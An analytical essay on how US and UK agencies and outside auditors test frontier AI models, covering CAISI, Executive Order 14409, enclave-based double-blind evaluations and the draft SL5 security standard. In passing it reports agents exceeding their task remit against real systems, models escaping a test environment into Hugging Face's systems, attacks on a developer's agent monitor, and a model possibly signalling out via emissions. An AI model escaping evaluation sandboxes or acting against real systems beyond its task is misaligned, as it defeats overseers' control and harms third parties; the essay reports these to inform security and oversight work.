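On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier agreements giving NIST access to their major new models before and after release. Those agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Meta still hadn't signed an agreement in late June, when Hale (2026) reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that the White House was pressing it to join.

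Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with reduced safeguards, or none. An ordinary version usually refuses to help with a cyberattack, which keeps evaluators from seeing how much it could help criminals who find a way around the refusal. But a version that refuses nothing is more dangerous than the public one if an attacker gains access to it. Someone who stole an evaluator's login could use it immediately, without stealing the weights.

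Evaluators from across government can take part, and they give feedback through TRAINS, a taskforce that CAISI convenes. The announcement doesn't give the number of people who can access the models. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, presumably because some of the most useful questions about weapons are secret. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the tests will take place in such environments, but NIST's wording only establishes that they can.

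### Up to 30 days for the government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Its third section (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) sets up a separate review only of hacking ability and gives the National Security Agency (NSA) the leading role.

Several agencies first develop a classified set of tests and a threshold. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building the model.

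If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A draft from May reportedly set the period at 90 days. The developer and the government choose the partners together. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so officials may have longer than that before its public release.

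The order makes this access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection", along with rules on use and disclosure. Insider risk matters because a developer that lends an unreleased model has to trust people it did not hire and cannot dismiss. But the order leaves the definition of "appropriate" to a later framework, so it doesn't specify, for example, whether evaluators must work in pairs or whether anyone records what they type.

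Under the order, none of this may be read as a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss risks if major developers do not take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the time allowed is too short. It adds that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers, an objection that also applies to a shared facility.

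### The framework that stayed secret

The agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to finish the framework. On August 3, Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that a White House official had said it was done. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report results. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

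The White House had not published the text of its framework for testing AI models when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on September 10, and it still had not in mid-October. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

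*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the framework exempts open-weight models made by US companies. If so, the exemption seems backwards. Nobody can recall published weights, so testing an open-weight model could prevent harm only before its release.

The secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published. There is a reasonable case for hiding the test questions, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them. The case for hiding the rules for protecting a borrowed model seems weaker. The Census Bureau, for example, publishes its handbook for researchers.

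### Who gets a model first

While the agencies were writing the framework, the administration was already influencing releases by other means.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 2 | Trump signs the order, which describes the review as voluntary |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and public access to them ends |
| June 26 | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request |
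| July 8 | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| July 17 | CNBC reports that the White House is deciding who gets early access to new models |

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a Center for American Progress article by Conner, describes most of these events. Conner, who also wrote the October piece on the unpublished framework, argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did, without explicit authority from Congress. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a fierce critic of the administration, but part of the article's evidence is OpenAI's own statement that it limited the GPT-5.6 launch because the government asked.

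*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners given early access to their cybersecurity models. The companies had previously chosen these users themselves. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. The export controls had been lifted by September. According to an earlier ITPro article, linked from its *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access to get the controls lifted.

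A developer in that position is hardly acting voluntarily. Such pressure can give evaluators access to models they would not otherwise see, but it also weakens the argument that a government host has less of a stake in the findings than the developer, because a government that decides who may use a model, and when, has a large stake in those findings.

### Britain's institute

The UK AI Security Institute has a longer public record of testing. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (December 2025) put the total at more than 30. The Institute found that the models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, and that all of them were vulnerable to jailbreaks.

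Evaluators can find all of this by sending prompts and grading the answers. The Institute also gives models tools and has them work through a simulated attack as agents, and its specialists look for weaknesses in developers' safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave it in-depth access for the safeguard work, including tools and details of their safeguards that they don't publish, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Knowing how a filter works makes it much easier to find inputs that get past it. Evaluators don't need the model's weights or activations for this.

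There is good evidence that the Institute has tested model versions with weakened safeguards. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* lists reduced safeguards among the risks exposed by the Institute's tests in July 2026, and in December the Institute reported a cyber test of two OpenAI models with their safeguards off. There is no evidence that it has read or changed the internals of a closed model. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had even piloted white-box access to a closed model.

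British access also depends on companies' goodwill. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the Institute, although similar US organisations received it, according to a Financial Times report relayed by ITPro. It was the first time Anthropic had left the Institute out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic hadn't explained why when ITPro published, and British officials reportedly feared a wider protectionist shift among US companies. The unpublished American framework could be relevant, since outsiders don't know whether it restricts sharing with allies, but no report has established a connection.

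At about the same time, however, OpenAI let the Institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in August but would not rule out making such tests mandatory. A British law might still have limited effect, because an American company could delay its British launch or be under US government orders not to share its model.

### When the model is the one that gets out

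In 122 test runs between July 25 and 28, 2026, the Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluators had given the agents internet access, to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents used it against real systems. This danger differs from most of those posed by outside access, which involve people who want to steal something.

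According to the Institute, the agents "took sustained action against real people" beyond the remit of their task. It identified no resulting harm. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reported that the Institute could resume most of its work that week. By then it had tightened control of internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. The runs took place in late July and the Institute reported the incident in August, so the pause must have lasted between one and two months. The pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra took place during the pause, so it presumably excluded the riskiest cyber evaluations.

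The weights didn't leak in this incident, and moving them to a different building would not have prevented it. Running the tests in a facility with no internet connection would have prevented it, but would also have made the tests less realistic. A closed site can host a copy of a company's network for an agent to attack, which is enough to answer many questions about hacking ability, but it can't easily reproduce the rest of the internet. A shared facility that hosts cyber tests will have to either give agents limited outside connections or leave some abilities unmeasured.

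### Where the weights are during a test

None of the public documents on these programmes shows whether the government receives a copy of the weights. NIST, the executive order and the British institute all use the word "access", which could mean an account on the developer's servers or a copy on a government drive. Testing in a classified environment is compatible with either, since a developer could deliver a copy, as OpenAI did for Venado, or run the model itself on cloud servers that the government has approved for classified data. The protection against insider risk would make sense in both cases, because an insider with only an account can still leak what a model does.

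The risk of theft is much higher if the government holds a copy of the weights than if it uses a remote account. The earlier examples used an invented yearly risk of 3% for a site that holds a copy and 0.1% for a remote account. At those rates, a copy that the government keeps for 30 days and then deletes has a 0.25% chance of being stolen in that time. An account open for the same 30 days adds less than 0.01%. If the government forgets to delete the copy, or keeps it for later comparisons, the risk is 3% for each year it stays.

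The 30-day limit does more to protect each model than to protect the government site. If developers submitted twelve models in a year, one after another, and the site kept each for the full 30 days, it would hold an unreleased frontier model for 360 days of the year, and a thief would have little reason to prefer one model over another. Deletion is also hard to prove, because a developer can't inspect a classified building to check that no backup remains.

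Leaving the model on the developer's servers avoids these problems but creates others. The developer could read the evaluators' questions, so the evaluators couldn't use secret ones, and a less scrupulous company could train its next model on the test. The developer could also, in principle, serve the evaluators a different model from the one it plans to sell. An evaluator with its own copy can be sure that the model doesn't change from day to day, but would still have to check that the copy matches the released version.

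CAISI is looking for a way to test models without the evaluator or the developer revealing its secrets. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing across organisations that don't fully trust each other. OpenMined's main tool, PySyft, lets researchers analyse data without seeing or copying it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. In a model test, the evaluator might similarly keep its questions private while the developer kept its weights private. The agreement covers research into such methods and isn't evidence that CAISI uses them in its regular tests.

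Governments could also build their own facilities to hold models safely. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed a much larger CAISI with its own high-security computing. This would make tests with secret questions easier, but it would also create another place from which models could be stolen.

### Delays and silence

Thirty days include 20 to 22 working days, about equal to the European norm and much longer than the one week that outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That may still be too short for testing a model that can work on its own for days. If each run takes three days, a team can fit in only about ten rounds, and it will want to use some of them to repeat results that look odd. Running many copies at once helps if the developer or the government supplies enough processors.

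The 30 days will also shrink quickly if officials have to negotiate terms, open accounts and load tools after the developer hands over the model. Agencies can avoid some of this delay with standing agreements like CAISI's and by using staff who already have clearances. But university experts in such fields as biological weapons or deceptive behaviour in AI are unlikely to get a clearance within 30 days, so relying on cleared staff excludes them.

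The larger drawback is probably that few people learn the results. The order lets agencies share their classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer might therefore be told that its model crossed the threshold but not which test it failed, and engineers without clearances might be unable to fix the problem.

In its unclassified work, CAISI has been more open about Chinese open-weight models than about American closed ones. The recent assessments of individual models on NIST's list of CAISI's public output are of Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Because their weights are open, CAISI could test them without asking for permission or promising confidentiality. The public has mostly learned of its findings on American closed models from the developers. NIST (2025) announced in September that CAISI and its British counterpart had found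 security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and it directed readers to the companies' blog posts for the details.

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes more than its American counterpart, including the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combines results from many models. Such reports show how fast abilities are growing, but outsiders can't repeat the experiments, and nobody else can even try if the model is unreleased. The only check may be to compare the American and British teams' results on the same model. Anthropic's decision ruled out that comparison for Mythos 5.1.

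The government uses this access to answer its own questions. CAISI's agreements don't help an academic who wants to study how a closed model represents the truth, because only evaluators chosen by the government get access. Several agencies may share one arrangement with a developer, much as several universities might share a facility, but outside teams cannot apply to join.

### Bringing in outside assessors

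The NSA helps set the threshold for covered models and then decides which models cross it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 9, 2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this makes the results less credible, because outside experts can't catch a mistake. The agency might let a dangerous model through, or hold back a harmless one because its tests measured the wrong thing.

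Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres work under long-term government contracts that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would judge, whereas private auditors often do. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a company could find out why it did or didn't qualify.

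The assessors would be only partly independent. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them and already pays for much of their work, so a centre that contradicted the NSA would be contradicting part of its main customer. It could much more easily resist pressure from OpenAI or Google. Independence from the government seems at least as valuable, since officials have lately used their power over releases quite freely, but this proposal does less to provide it. A second technical team that records its disagreements would still be better than none, especially if Congress can read them.

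Liu concedes that another assessor adds time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. That seems right about the cost, but the time may be harder to find. If the assessors have to work within the order's 30 days, a week spent bringing them in would use almost a quarter of the period. The effect on theft risk depends on whether the centres get remote accounts or permanent copies of the weights. At the same invented rates, four centres with accounts would add about 0.4% a year, while four with copies would add 11.5%.

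## Sealed hardware and secure rooms for outside auditors

An auditor who tests a closed model through its developer's interface has to show the developer the test questions. Running the test privately would require a copy of the weights, which developers refuse to hand over. NIST and the non-profit OpenMined have a research agreement to try to resolve this deadlock.

Auditors keep their questions secret because a test measures very little once a model has trained on it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had trained on leaked test questions. Some of these leaks probably happen by accident, when a company logs the questions and then trains on its logs. A promise not to keep logs helps only if everyone at the company honours it.

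*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect auditors' secrets less well than developers' secrets. Auditors could keep a test secret by running it on their own copy of the weights, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights for this purpose.

One solution is to put the model weights and the auditor's questions into a machine that neither the developer nor the auditor can look inside. A much older solution is to let the auditor into a guarded room.

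### A computer that its owner can't read

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a processor has to decrypt the data before it can calculate with it, and whoever runs the computer can then normally read it. Methods for calculating on encrypted data exist, but they are still too immature for large AI models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic.

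Confidential computing deals with this in hardware. The processor sets aside an isolated environment, called an enclave, whose memory even the computer's own operating system can't read. It also disables the debugging tools that engineers use to watch a program run. An audit would go roughly like this:

1. One party rents a machine with suitable processors and starts the enclave. The chip creates a fresh key to encrypt the enclave's main memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops.
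2. As the software loads, each layer calculates a fingerprint of the next, which would change if anyone altered a single character. The chip signs the fingerprints with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. This signed proof is the attestation.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, and compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed on. Each also sends a random number that the proof must contain, so that nobody can pass off an old proof as new.
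4. Each side releases its decryption key only to an enclave that has passed the check. The weights and the questions arrive encrypted, and only the enclave can open them.
5. The enclave runs the agreed program, sends the agreed result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

In step 4, a computer called a keyserver usually hands out the keys. Anthropic points out that the decision to trust an environment ultimately rests with the keyserver, so an auditor who relied on the developer's keyserver would be relying on the developer. Anthropic is exploring ways for other parties to check the code and run independent keyservers.

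The two sides still have to trust the cloud company and the chip manufacturer. Trask and colleagues explain that these companies could defeat the protection if they worked together.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined tried the idea in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used no real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset for the government's questions. A researcher wrote the test program using made-up versions of both, and each organisation reviewed and signed it before it ran on an Nvidia H100 processor in Microsoft's cloud.

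With everyone on one call, agreeing on the program and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files and doing the calculation accounted for 71 seconds of that, or about 4%. (A second account, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), says only that the run took under two hours.)

The first trial with real secrets on both sides came two years later. On August 27, 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts that no model had ever processed. They came from a safety benchmark called AILuminate and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content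 in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

The code that runs the model was harder to handle than the weights. Google's code contains trade secrets, but an auditor who can't read it can't tell whether it copies the questions somewhere. OpenMined's approach lets each side black out parts of its program, while a tool checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. Functions that add or multiply numbers are harmless, for example, because they can't send anything out of the enclave. The other side then knows that the hidden code does arithmetic but can't see the specific calculations.

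Google's engineers couldn't make Gemini fit this rule within the project, so some of its code remained uninspected, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and the machine was in Google's cloud. The protection depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not working together, but here the cloud company was also the developer that the questions were supposed to be hidden from. The pilot is good evidence that an enclave can keep test questions from accidentally entering training data, but much weaker evidence that it could stop a developer determined to read them. Using another company's cloud would help, but Google would then have to send its weights to a competitor's data center.

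The model also fit on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, while Kimi K3's file would need at least twenty of them. The 2024 team warned that large clusters add another way for secrets to leak, because the timing of messages between processors can reveal something about a model's design.

### Reading activations inside an enclave

AVERI and the Singapore institute could only send prompts and read answers (black-box access). Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to find hidden risks. Farrell works at Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank that has since designed a way to give evaluators deeper access without handing over the weights.

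Pour Demain's design gives the auditor instruments that work beside the weights inside an enclave. These instruments can record and alter activations, calculate gradients for the input, and show which of a model's specialised parts, known as experts, handle each token. Access rules restrict what the auditor can reach, and an export system limits and monitors what leaves the enclave. Altering activations probably calls for the strictest rules, since Hurel and colleagues rated write access the most dangerous kind.

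The instruments resemble those of NDIF, but the enclave would also hide the auditor's tests from the host and prove which code had run. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a very similar architecture and judges the underlying hardware ready for production use, but the instruments still need to be built and tested.

Pour Demain demonstrated part of its design in 2026 on GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight Nvidia H200 processors. It used vllm-lens, an interpretability library from the UK institute that copies out activations as each layer runs. The company Tinfoil provided the enclave service. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) of Tinfoil report that confidential computing slowed the work by 33–38%. Tinfoil sells this technology, so it would presumably prefer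 a lower number. It attributes most of the slowdown to how the instruments run, and says confidential computing usually slows work by 5–7%.

Its timings support that explanation:

| How the model ran | Without confidential computing | With it | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal fast mode | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Step-by-step mode | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Step-by-step mode, copying activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

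The times in seconds apparently come from a different model. For GLM-5.1, the slowdown was 6.7% in the fast mode and 33.4% with the instruments attached.

A computer's main processor sends commands to its graphics processor, and producing one token takes hundreds of them. In the fast mode, the software records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single command. A replay skips the code that copies activations, so the instruments need the step-by-step mode, in which the main processor sends each command separately. Confidential computing encrypts the link between the two processors, which adds a small delay to each command sent.

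The table also shows that encryption causes the smaller part of the slowdown. Switching from the fast mode to the instruments made each run take about 3.5 times as long without an enclave and about 4.4 times as long inside one. Much of this slowdown may be avoidable, since the software could keep the fast mode for layers that nobody is studying, but Tinfoil leaves that for later work.

Anyone can download GLM-5.1, so no developer had to rely on the arrangement to keep a model secret. Google did rely on an enclave to protect a secret model, but gave its evaluators much less access than evaluators had to GLM-5.1. No published trial seems to have given evaluators that level of access to a secret model.

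### When the agreed program gives too much away

Attestation proves that the agreed program ran, but the two sides may have agreed to a bad program. If a reviewer misses a line that writes weights into the results, the enclave will still run it.

Keeping the results small limits how much information each run can leak. A score from 0 to 100 with two decimal places has 10,001 possible values, so it can carry only about 13 bits, whatever the program does. Extracting Kimi K3's weights this way would take more than 900 billion runs. The auditor's secrets are much smaller, so they are easier to steal. A 200-character question is 1,600 bits, and a developer with dishonest code in the enclave could extract it from about 120 scores. OpenMined's software lets the two sides choose who receives the results, and sending them only to the auditor would prevent this.

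An auditor who wants activations needs far more than 13 bits, which again makes it hard to tell research from theft. Anthropic is considering a limit on outgoing data for servers that hold decrypted weights.

Approval is also slow for exploratory work. In the 2024 pilot, agreeing on one simple program took almost 27 minutes, even though none of the people involved had anything to hide. At that rate, twenty variations would take nine hours. Trask and colleagues found in 2026 that legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck. RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, include code that is specified in advance, audited and signed. Researchers can easily meet that condition when running a fixed benchmark, but not when following up a strange result.

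In Pour Demain's design, a set of instruments is approved once and the auditor can then combine them freely. This seems more promising for research, but someone would still have to show that no combination reveals the weights, as some combinations do on NDIF.

In a shared facility, enclaves could also hide each team's code from the operator and from rival teams. But the operator then couldn't inspect the code for attempts to steal the weights, and would depend on automatic checks like OpenMined's approved list.

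### People who can touch the machine

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) warns that someone with physical access to the hardware can recover a model's weights even when confidential computing is on. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, found in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but adds significant protection as one layer among several. The agency concluded that confidential computing can't secure an entire system on its own.

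*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the harder case of governments checking on each other. It says that it is unclear how well current implementations would withstand attackers and that new chips may be necessary, and it estimates that secure evaluations of this kind are one to four years away. Google ran its pilot 14 months later, but with participants who were cooperating.

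The machine's location therefore matters. If it is in the developer's building, the developer's staff could tamper with it to read the questions. If it is in the auditor's office, a thief would only have to get past the auditor's locks to reach the weights, and stolen weights would be worse than exposed questions. A guarded site with a neutral host suits both sides better. The guards can stop people from opening the machine, and the enclave can stop administrators who can log in but have no reason to be near the hardware from reading what is inside. In the earlier calculation, this would lower h, the chance of a theft from the facility itself. It would reduce r less, because an enclave can't tell whether a thief is using an approved auditor's account.

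### A guarded room and a bare terminal

On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed methods that intelligence agencies and the nuclear industry already use. One of their examples was a 70-billion-parameter model that the French company Mistral had shared with a few other companies. An employee of one of those companies leaked it in January 2024.

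One proposal is for auditors to work in secure rooms, which governments already build to detailed specifications. Auditors would leave their phones and bags at the door, the walls would block sound and radio signals, and armed guards would stand outside. Inside, the auditor could do anything with the model. A cheaper alternative is a laptop much like the Census Bureau's thin clients, which would not let the auditor print files or copy them to a drive. The company could lock the laptop remotely if the auditor did something suspicious.

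Both methods work because people copy information very slowly. Writing out Kimi K3's file by hand would take about 30,000 years at 200 characters a minute and two characters per byte. Auditors can still remember ideas and share them outside.

Volkov and colleagues leave for later work the costs of such rooms and whether working in one would cut productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten. They believe rooms in universities and AI hubs could be cost-effective, and say that universities already have some. Economists' use of confidential data fell by more than half 50 miles from a centre, so location would matter a great deal if auditors behave similarly.

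Some evaluators have recently worked inside developers' offices, though with less freedom than the proposal would give them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two visits by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

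At OpenAI, the visitors could ask staff how they had put the data together and then request more complete records, which isn't possible with a fixed program in an enclave. But the visitors couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, so working on site didn't guarantee deep access. The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host more evaluators.

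Visitors can also overhear things unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues recommend escorts, company-managed devices, checks on what leaves the building and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Some senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With strict enough terms, an evaluator might be less likely than the developer's own employees to carry secrets to a rival, since those employees may be free to join one without waiting.

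However, these precautions let the developer see what the auditor is doing. A company that supplies the laptop and reads the notes can also read the test questions. Rooms are therefore better for open-ended investigations, and enclaves are better for fixed tests whose questions must stay secret. An auditor could use both, exploring a model in the room and then running a secret final test in an enclave.

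### What auditors can ask for

The European Union's code of practice requires developers that sign it to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. The code also treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so outside evaluators have a recognised role and a reasonable amount of time. Pour Demain has argued in a policy brief on the code that current black-box testing is insufficient. According to OpenMined's *Model Access for Evaluations*, Pour Demain asks for a combination that includes de facto white-box access, and cites the 2024 pilot as evidence that secure methods are viable. The pilot is weak evidence for this because it used GPT-2 and five rows of public data.

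*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed that auditors examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would get access to model internals, training processes, records of computing use and staff, in proportion to the audit's scope. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement. AI could also summarise or analyse documents too secret to share directly, though the auditors would then have to trust the AI's work.

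The proposal defines four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. Level 2 gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word. It is their near-term goal for the leading developers. They think Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

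Attestation could help expose a developer that submits a safer model for testing than the one it sells. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs a benchmark in an enclave and publishes the signed result in a public registry, so that users can check whether the model they are using is compliant. The prototype ran on Amazon's enclaves at 2.2 times the cost of an ordinary processor. The developer would also have to serve its customers from enclaves, because a proof about the audited copy doesn't verify a different copy running elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that the secure auditing infrastructure in use falls short of what is possible.

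## The draft Security Level 5 standard and its weight enclaves

Enclaves and secure rooms each protect one part of an audit. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the most detailed public design for a whole site that guards a model's weights. Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati and four colleagues published it as a preliminary draft in March 2026. It aims at SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels.

All six belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025. One of them, Philip Reiner, is also chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank whose page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists the team. About 100 people took part in the technical work, including security engineers from AI companies and data-centre operators. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity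 director of the NSA, with a note that they don't necessarily endorse the draft.

The draft is version 0.1 and covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Unlike the census centres, the standard has no operating record to judge it by.

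The draft assumes an attacker about as strong as attackers get, with an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and can draw on state infrastructure and on access that their government has built up over decades.

The draft standard's main use case is a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could tolerate a network with no outside connections. A shared facility exists to serve outsiders, which causes most of the difficulties in applying the draft to one.

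### A network inside a network

The outer layer is the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any other network. It can join several sites, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco, over encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

All the network's equipment must be in a "Red Zone", a space that meets the applicable parts of the US intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell that blocks sound and radio signals, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, a camera or a microphone. People enter through a small lobby with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague.

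Weight enclaves are isolated subnetworks inside the SL5 Network. They hold the weights and every system that works on them directly, including those for training, fine-tuning and interpretability. A weight enclave is a group of machines, unlike the enclave inside a processor that hid AVERI's questions from Google. The chips in a weight enclave still need similar protection.

Each weight enclave must stay within a single facility, but the draft doesn't specify whether it needs its own building, its own room or only its own racks. The draft bans direct network connections between enclaves at different sites, so anything too large for the outbound limit has to travel between them on encrypted drives, much as o3's weights were carried to Los Alamos in briefcases.

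The racks need shielding that weakens radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Spies can extract information from the faint signals that computers give off. The draft adds that an advanced model might deliberately vary these signals to communicate with someone outside.

Staff have to test and cryptographically sign all code before it runs in a weight enclave. The chips run only signed code and support attestation. But an attacker may be able to steal the weights by combining permitted operations, as a user of NDIF could with ordinary multiplications.

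The draft suggests two possible defences. The chip's firmware could reject any sequence of operations that nobody has approved. Alternatively, the operator could merge many operations into one larger unit, called a fused kernel, after checking that it can't leak weights, either by itself or in combination with others. Either defence might suit a model that handles similar requests all day, but both would be awkward for a researcher whose next step depends on the last result. The draft lists their feasibility for interpretability work as an open question.

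Current chips don't meet all the requirements either. In Nvidia's Blackwell processors, memory isolation depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial security guarantees exclude physical attacks. Manufacturers have to add the missing features while designing a chip, which is one reason the task force published its requirements early.

### Escorts and custodians

The draft puts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. The obligations accumulate from one level to the next.

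| Level | What the person accepts | How the employer checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard nondisclosure agreement and monitoring | Background form, periodic criminal checks, account audits |
| SenL-3 | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Giving notice of travel, two-person approval of critical operations | Interviews with the person and with references |
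| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians of the weights, restrictions after leaving | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring |

Employers repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Two people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. Software can enforce the two-person rule by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's half works alone.

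The same two-person principle applies to the rooms. Only people with SenL-5 clearance may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and someone must log what they do.

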